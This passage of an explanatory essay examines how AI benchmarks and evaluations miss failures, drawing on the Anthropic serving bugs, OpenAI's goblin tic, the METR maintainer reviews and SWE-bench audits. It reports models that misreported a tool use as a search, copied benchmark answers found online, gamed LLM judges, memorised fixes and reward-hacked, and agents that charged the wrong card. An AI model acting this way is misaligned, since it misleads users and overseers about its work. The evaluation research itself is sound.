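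The third was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most probable next words, and in some configurations the bug made this method return completely wrong results. It could drop the most probable word. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

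Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and releases them to a small group first. It says it missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which makes d small in the formula. A stray character halfway through a solution may look absurd to the user and still leave the final answer correct. The initial misrouting also had a small p. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

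By the worst hour, p was no longer small. If every misrouted answer had been wrong, a benchmark of only a few hundred answers, run on the affected servers, would have shown the drop. But the misrouted answers were degraded, not necessarily wrong, and a benchmark run outside the production system would not have been affected by the routing error. Anthropic now plans to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

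People had trouble diagnosing the bugs too, and users could see that something was wrong well before anyone knew the cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

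### Why more users than requests are affected

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. That is far above the initial 0.8% because the two percentages count different things, and a person who makes many requests has many chances to meet the fault. If each request fails independently with probability p, the chance that a user with k requests meets at least one failure is

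1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 0.8%, only 44 requests are needed to reach 30%. This calculation doesn't reconstruct the actual incident, in which the rate changed over time and requests were not independent. Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too.

Sticky routing, which keeps each user on the same server, changes who gets the failures without changing the average. Suppose 1,000 users make 50 requests each, and 0.8% of the 50,000 requests are misrouted. If the 400 bad requests are scattered at random, about a third of the users get at least one, and most of those get only one. With sticky routing, eight users get 50 bad answers each and the other 992 get none. The rate per request is 0.8% in both cases. Scattered failures are a minor annoyance that many users may not report, but with sticky routing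 the product seems completely broken to eight people, and almost everyone they complain to finds that it works.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both per-message and per-user rates, though for a different matter, signs of distress in what users write. It estimates that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of the users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, it estimates 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users. If such messages were scattered at random, the ratio of the per-user rate to the per-message rate would roughly equal the number of messages an average user sends in a week. The ratio of seven for psychosis or mania therefore suggests that the same people send such messages repeatedly, unless users send only about seven messages a week.

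The rate per user is the more useful figure for a failure that does its damage the first time, such as deleting someone's files. A benchmark of separate prompts can't measure this rate because its data doesn't include users.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

Other failures are common enough to notice but do almost no harm each time. The goblins that Rogero describes as a reward-model failure are one example. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) contrasts them with bugs that show up as a collapsing evaluation score or a spike in a training metric. A single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming.

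In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to look for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the search. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still too rare to cause much alarm.

With GPT-5.4, both users and staff noticed a bigger increase, and OpenAI looked at where the goblins were appearing. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options was "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. This setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions was therefore

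(66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. Averaging hides most of this. The rate over all responses comes to 0.025 × 78 + 0.975 × 1, or about 2.9 times the rate outside the Nerdy setting.

The Nerdy instructions only partly explained the habit, so OpenAI audited the rewards used in training. It compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured the outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. This means d had the wrong sign during training.

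That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It concluded that the style had spread from the Nerdy setting to others, and suspected that reusing the model's answers as training examples had reinforced it. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

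OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction.

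Even a well-designed grader would have had difficulty catching this failure if it scored one answer at a time. Each goblin might be a good joke, but the problem is repetition across answers, which doesn't affect the score of any single answer. Someone who uses the model every day compares answers without trying to. A simple word count also revealed the habit, but only after a person had identified which word to count.

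### Changes that cancel out

Comparing the Nerdy setting with the others is an example of slicing, which can also reveal changes that the overall average conceals. If slice k makes up a share wₖ of the data and its mean changes by Δₖ, the overall mean changes by

Σ wₖΔₖ

Suppose 90% of a benchmark is in English and 10% is in Thai. If a new version gains 1 point in English and loses 9 in Thai, the overall mean changes by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. More data won't make the mean show the loss in Thai, because the true mean is unchanged.

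Each group's share of the data can shift too. If a model's success rate falls from 80% to 78% in English and from 50% to 48% in Thai, while English grows from half of all conversations to 80%, the overall rate rises from 65% to 72%. A fixed benchmark avoids this, and a proper A/B test largely does because it assigns users at random, but comparing this month's live conversations with last month's does not.

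Slicing only works if someone has recorded the feature that matters. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a model that looked for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

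For pneumothorax, the overall AUC was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax and that is easy to see on an X-ray. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, which showed that the AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected how well the model found patients whom doctors had already treated. It hid the weaker performance on untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening.

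Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain important subgroups nobody has labelled. They describe three ways to find them. Experts can list and label the subgroups in advance, but they may leave one out. An auditor can look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare subgroup. An algorithm can also group similar images and flag the groups with many errors. A simple version of this worked fairly well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of one high-error group and 84% of a low-error group. On limb X-rays, it barely separated images with metal hardware from those without.

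Recent work runs into the same difficulties. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures don't always match the patient data developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a problem with automatic grouping, which usually relies on the network's internal representation of each image. Training tends to make the network less sensitive to irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a scanner produced the image. If some of that variation causes errors, the network may have discarded the information needed to find them.

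More slices also mean less data in each. In a second dataset, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a model detected 98.1% of all hip fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. There were 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0% estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Testing many slices produces false alarms as well. If nothing has changed and a developer tests 100 slices at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear to have changed. A bad score on one slice is a good reason to read its outputs, but isn't enough to establish a failure.

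### From thousands of prompts to billions of uses

Even a test with no failures is weak evidence about a widely used product. By the rule of three, 3,000 prompts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At 0.1%, a billion queries would produce a million failures. According to the same study, models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures.

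One response is to test on many more realistic conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's reply, and has the new model write another. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, and its estimates of how often undesired behaviours would occur were off by a factor of 1.5 at the median, but some were further off. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast that "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 turns. The actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

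OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from tests that contain none. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a test might still comply once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of compliance the query's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful output, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the output to appear.

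Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues study how that maximum grows with the number of queries. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

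log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to find the score that one query in n should exceed.

The table below gives an invented example. When the number of queries increases from 100 to 1,000, the highest elicitation probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third of its current size.

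| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

The developer in this example would probably have seen no failures in testing, yet should expect some users to find a prompt that causes one fairly often. Small risks also add up, even when no single query looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%.

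Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a release look safer than it is.

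The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test and assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers.

That assumption matters because, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, the forecast can be far too low when real use includes a rare type of input that the test lacks. For prompts labelled "toxic" in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They argue that no forecast based only on common inputs can do better if scores on those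 inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones. They propose training the model itself so that its worst behaviour is easier to predict. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

Other researchers estimate rare probabilities by steering the sampling towards the failure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift sampling towards partly written outputs that seem more likely to end in the failure, and correct the estimate for this shift. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical.

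All these estimates need a rule for deciding which outputs count as failures, so someone has to specify the failure first. That is possible for instructions to make a known poison, but before November 2025 probably no one at OpenAI would have asked for a forecast of how often goblins would appear in its models' outputs.

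## Checking which quality the score measures

Even a score that is free of exploits and precise enough to show small changes can mislead people who read it as evidence of something broader than it measures. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 tasks built from real bug reports. The evaluation company Vals AI lists results for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, that work out to about 97% of those tasks. A manager could easily take this to mean the model can fix 97% of the bugs in their own company's software.

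You can check which quality a score measures by writing down what the grader inspects and what people will use the score to claim. The grader for SWE-bench Verified runs the project's tests on the changed code, but people use the score to claim that the model can resolve issues in real software. The next step is to look for outputs that pass the tests but that nobody would want in the software. A fix might duplicate code from elsewhere in the project, ignore the project's conventions, or break a feature that no test covers. The model may produce such a fix while trying to do exactly what the issue asked, without exploiting the tests.

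Such outputs are easy to imagine, but finding out how common they are requires showing the outputs to people who know what the software needs.

### Test-passing code in front of maintainers

In open-source projects, people propose changes as pull requests (PRs), and programmers called maintainers either merge them or ask for revisions. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The AI changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

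METR did not tell the maintainers where any change came from. It asked them to review as they normally would, except that they could not run the project's automatic checks and were to overlook missing tests. In the main analysis, they saw only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted all the others as rejected.

The 47 human changes were the original fixes, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections of AI changes must therefore also reflect how strict or inconsistent reviewers are. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so if maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is

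34/68 = 50%

If maintainers accept 68% of the changes that deserve merging and none of the rest, they will accept 34% of the changes from a model whose changes deserve merging half the time. The test score needs no correction, because all the human changes pass the tests.

On average, the acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score with the adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. The average rates in the table follow from these two gaps and the 68% baseline.

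| | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | about 58% | about 23% | 34.9 points |
| After adjustment | about 58% | about 33% | 24.2 points |

On these averages, about 60% of the test-passing changes would fail review before the adjustment and about 40% after it. METR summarizes this as "roughly half".

The baseline is the least certain part of the calculation. It comes from only 47 human changes, so the 68% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 55% would shrink the gap to about 16 points, and dividing by 81% would widen it to about 30, so the gap is substantial across the whole range.

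The maintainers might also have rejected good work over minor problems. To test this, METR asked them how close each change was to being mergeable, as a percentage, and counted anything above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human changes met this lower standard, but the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

The main reason maintainers gave for each rejection was that the change didn't fix the issue or contained bugs, that it broke other code, or that its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. A change that doesn't fix the issue is a false pass even if people read the score only as a count of fixed bugs. Poor quality makes the score misleading only if people read it as a measure of usable work. GPT-5 had 61 test-passing changes and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality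 than the Anthropic models.

Blinding matters because reviewers judge code differently when they know an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of code reviewers, asked how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation after it had passed the automatic checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI-generated change lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. METR's maintainers may still have guessed the origin of some changes from their style, or recognised an old fix, so blinding reduced this bias but probably did not eliminate it.

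METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a change after review. Better instructions might also have solved many of the quality problems. The latest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest, so the average of 24 may not accurately predict the gap in any other project.

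### Missing tests and documentation

An earlier, much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), did count missing tests against the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts and found none ready to merge.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
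|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Attempts that passed the tests were far more likely to have the core function right, but they had the other problems about as often as attempts that failed. Only four attempts passed, so this is weak evidence. None of the four was mergeable, but there would be a 1 in 16 chance of that even if half of all test-passing changes were mergeable. The result therefore doesn't show that the mergeable share was much lower than in the later study.

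The four attempts still had some use. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one mergeable, while the original maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to complete a task. This very rough estimate suggests that the test score was better evidence that an attempt gives a programmer a head start than that it does the programmer's job. Both projects have unusually high standards, and the missing documentation might matter less in other settings.

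### What newer models have changed

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of METR's blind review with models released in 2026. The closest follow-up is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that open-source maintainers wrote for their own projects. For each task, the maintainers listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero, and other changes earn points for qualities such as readability. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

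One task asked for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, so an ordinary test would pass. Under the benchmark's criteria, this is a reason not to merge the code, because if someone later changes where the function sends its output, only the first line of the warning will go to the new destination.

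FrontierCode doesn't measure the same gap as METR's study, because a change also scores zero if it doesn't work. A low score therefore doesn't show how much working code fell short on quality. Automated graders, some of them LLM judges, apply the maintainers' criteria. The company behind the benchmark also sells a coding agent.

A grader that covers more qualities still produces an average. Snorkel AI (2026) reports the same "tasteful solve rate" on Senior SWE-Bench, 34.7%, for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model succeeded on 33 tasks, but all three succeeded on only 13 of the same tasks, and just one model succeeded on another 24.

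Data from ordinary software projects look more favourable. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that projects merge 84.3% of pull requests from Claude, 73.5% from OpenAI's Codex and 43% from Devin. But these reviews weren't blind. People using an agent can also choose which changes to submit and improve them after feedback, whereas METR's figures are for a single unaided attempt.

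A merge is itself only a proxy for good code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents wrote to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower on its main workload. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the change worked.

### Wrong credit cards and answers found online

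The same check is useful for agents that browse the web or serve customers. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for 21,730 rollouts in all. They then used language models to search the transcripts from four of the benchmarks for particular behaviours, and checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand.

AssistantBench, one of the four, gives agents questions that should take several steps of web research and grades the final answer. People read the score as a measure of research ability, but in eight cases the agent had found the benchmark's answer online, in the published dataset or in a paper. Some agents also raised their accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of doing the required search.

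In airline tasks, some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details. Suppose two booking agents each fail on 10 of 100 requests. The first hands all ten to a human colleague, which costs $5 per request. The second hands over nine and charges $600 to the wrong card for the tenth. Both are 90% accurate, but the first agent's failures cost $50 and the second's cost $645.

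In τ-Bench Airline, as described earlier, GPT-4 Turbo gave in to pushy customers about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, despite a similar score. Whether this matters depends on how many real customers are pushy. Suppose a benchmark has 13 tasks with pushy customers and 12 with ordinary ones. Agent X solves 6 of the tasks with pushy customers and 4 of the others, while agent Y solves 3 and 7 respectively, so both score 40%. If three quarters of an airline's real customers were pushy, X would succeed about 43% of the time and Y about 32%.

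### Correct outputs that score zero

Reading can also reveal false fails. Kirgis and colleagues looked for them in the τ-Bench Airline transcripts of 13 models. They scored the models by pass^5, an estimate of how often an agent would succeed at a task five times out of five:

pass^5 = (1/T) Σ C(cₜ, 5)/C(nₜ, 5)

T is the number of tasks, nₜ is the number of attempts at task t, cₜ is the number of those that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With exactly five attempts, a task counts as 1 if all five succeed and 0 otherwise. A task with nine successes in ten attempts counts as 126/252 = 0.5. An agent that always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks has a pass^5 of 0.80, while one with an 80% chance of success on each attempt at every task has an expected pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

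The researchers began with tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively badly. An LLM judge read the instructions, the transcript and the official answer, but not the score, and decided whether the attempt should have passed. The researchers then checked each task themselves and found faults in 25 of the 50. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the models' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

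An average of 20.8% on 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is equivalent to 10, so the faulty tasks had contributed almost nothing to the original score. Removing any 25 tasks that nearly every agent fails would raise the average by a similar amount, even if those tasks were fair, so the rise alone is not evidence of faults. That evidence comes from reading the tasks and transcripts, and another team had independently found many of the same problems. We also don't know what the agents would score if someone repaired the faulty tasks, since the agents might still fail some of them.

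OpenAI has found similar faults in coding benchmarks. It had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems, partly to remove unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults:

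- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix with a different function name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One original change had fixed three bugs, and the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.
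- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page on how it runs the benchmark, cites the research institute's earlier estimate of 5 to 10% and now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass.

False fails also affect METR's comparison, which assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption on a small, non-random set of failed changes, and maintainers found valid changes for only 1 of 27 issues. Correcting for that rate made little difference. But a result of 1 in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, and a rate that high would reduce the adjusted gap from 24 points to about 12.

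A very high score is suspicious when 82 of the problems are faulty. Claude Opus 5 fails only about 16 tasks on Vals AI's figures, so it must pass at least 66 of the 82 that OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Memory could explain some of these passes. Every model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI's report does not cover Claude Opus 5, and a model might infer some missing details from a project's conventions, so some of the 66 passes may not come from memory.

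OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

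Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro can raise scores instead of lowering them. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. This may help explain the best pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Without examining individual tasks, nobody can tell whether the score is too high or too low.

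### The objection that only outcomes matter

Some people would say that none of this reading is necessary, because only outcomes matter. As Kirgis and colleagues describe their argument, an agent's success through a shortcut nobody foresaw is a sign of ability, and evaluators shouldn't dictate how it works. They would add that separate tests can cover safety and serious mistakes.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave in practice, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the agent's software or surroundings. To judge that, evaluators need to see patterns of behaviour across many transcripts.

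The benchmark's questions represent other questions whose answers nobody has published, and an agent can't answer those by looking them up online. Lookup may still satisfy someone who only wants a published fact and doesn't care whether the agent took it from a dataset.

The reply is hardly needed for METR's March 2026 study, because the maintainers read the finished change, not the agent's route to it. A broken feature or duplicated code is an outcome even if no test checks for it, and so is a flight charged to the wrong card. People who care only about outcomes therefore have reason to distrust a score that records so few of them.

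The case for relying on the test score is stronger when the standards themselves are in doubt. METR thinks it somewhat unlikely that documentation and formatting will matter less once AI agents do most of the programming, because they become more useful as projects grow. If a project did decide that it no longer needed them, it would accept more of the changes that pass the tests, and the test score would be better evidence of useful work.

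## Judging tone, coherence and legitimacy

METR's maintainers could explain why they rejected a change, and a benchmark designer can turn many of their reasons into tests. Tone, coherence and legitimacy are harder to score. Readers often notice within seconds that a reply is condescending, that a report contradicts itself or that an agent copied its answer, but there is no agreed automatic measure of these qualities. Whether they can be measured at all depends on what makes each one hard to score.

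### Tone depends on the person and the moment

A cheerful "No problem at all, happy to help!" suits a customer returning shoes. It is painful for someone closing a dead parent's account, and a regular customer may be sick of it by the twentieth time. A grader that receives only the reply must give it the same score in all three cases. Even a grader that receives the whole conversation may not have information about the bereavement or the previous nineteen replies.

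Developers therefore use substitutes, the most direct of which is asking people which of two replies they prefer. On the public website Chatbot Arena, two anonymous models answer a user's prompt, and the user learns their names only after voting. Each voter knows what they wanted, but adding up the votes hides whose taste they reflect. If 80% of users prefer a chatty model to a terse one, the chatty model wins 80% of the votes, and its rank doesn't show that the other 20% would be happier with the terse one. Someone who votes on a single reply also can't object to a habit that annoys people only when it is repeated, like ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. Votes can also reward flattery, a problem familiar from the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

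Votes also tend to favour long and well-formatted replies. A common way to turn votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength and estimates

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the strengths of models A and B. Chatbot Arena offers a correction called style control, which can be thought of as an extra term for differences in length and formatting. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, so that a − b is about 0.41, and A's replies are 300 words longer. If the votes on all models show that every extra 100 words is worth 0.1, length explains 0.3 of A's lead. The remaining 0.11 would give A only about 53% of the votes against an equally strong rival to B whose replies were as long as its own.

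If the extra words contained something useful, the correction takes away credit that A deserved. It also makes tone harder to measure. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its model of that name, lists tone among the style features that the correction separates from content, so the better the correction works, the less the ranking reflects tone.

LLM judges are cheaper than voters but have similar weaknesses. DeepSeek used an earlier model to compare pairs of answers, then trained a reward model for helpfulness on the results. As a precaution, it ran each comparison four times with the answers in random order, because a judge may favour whichever comes first, and kept only the pairs with a clear average preference. It also kept preferred and rejected answers comparable in length across the dataset. Training could still exploit errors in the reward model. In one experiment,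 the reward rose while the trained model's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek found that using preference rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

An LLM judge's preferences can differ greatly from a reader's. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that returned the same text for every instruction. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions, an LLM judge compared this text with GPT-4's answer to each instruction. The text's win rate was 76.9%, which the benchmark's correction for length raised to 86.5% because the text was short. The best verified entry at the time had 57.5% after the same correction.

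Any reader would have seen that the text answered nothing. It won because it imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions, which led the judge to compare invented answers instead of the real ones. Constant texts that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time, so simple boasting rarely worked. The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and we can't infer from this result how current judges would do. Anyone who relies on a judge can still test it by submitting a few answers that ought to lose every comparison and checking whether they do.

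Word lists are the crudest substitute for a human reader. A company that counts apologies as a sign of courtesy will count "Sorry, but you should have read the terms" as courteous. Longer responses can also score higher just because they contain more words. DeepSeek tracked how reflective R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, became during training by counting words such as "wait", "mistake" and "however", which three experts had suggested as typical of reflection. The count rose five- to sevenfold, but the responses also grew much longer, so part of the rise may be due only to their length. A rate per thousand words would correct for this.

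### Coherence is a relation between distant parts

Suppose the third paragraph of a report says that a factory closed in May, and the seventeenth gives its output for July. Neither paragraph looks wrong on its own, so a grader that scores paragraphs one at a time would pass both. If the overall score is the average of the paragraph scores, shuffling the paragraphs wouldn't change it. Comparing every pair of paragraphs would catch this contradiction, but a 20-paragraph report has 190 pairs, and some contradictions only appear across three or more passages.

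A well-known case from training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in a paper that Nature published that September. The company trained the model by reinforcement learning alone, on problems with checkable answers. The reward was

reward = accuracy + format

The reward for accuracy depended on the final answer or, for programs, on test cases. The reward for format depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. Neither measured how readable that reasoning was. During training, the model's success rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Switching between the languages is a problem for a reader who can't follow both, even though neither language is an error in itself.

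When it trained R1, DeepSeek added a reward for consistent language:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning

If the target is English and 850 of 1,000 words are English, the language reward is 0.85. DeepSeek added this directly to the other rewards. Replacing the 150 non-English words with English would add 0.15. Assuming that a correct answer earns 1, mixing languages this much would still increase the expected total reward if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points.

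To see how much the new reward hurt performance, DeepSeek trained a small model, with about 7 billion parameters, both with and without it. Language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward but remained stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek accepted this drop because people prefer readable reasoning, although the effect on the full-size R1 may have been different.

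The formula measures only language mixing, which is one symptom of incoherence. A random string of English words or a self-contradictory English argument would still score 1. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that R1 still mixed languages despite the reward, and it questions whether this is a fault. When the researchers restricted models' reasoning to a widely used script such as Latin or Chinese, performance on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese improved significantly.

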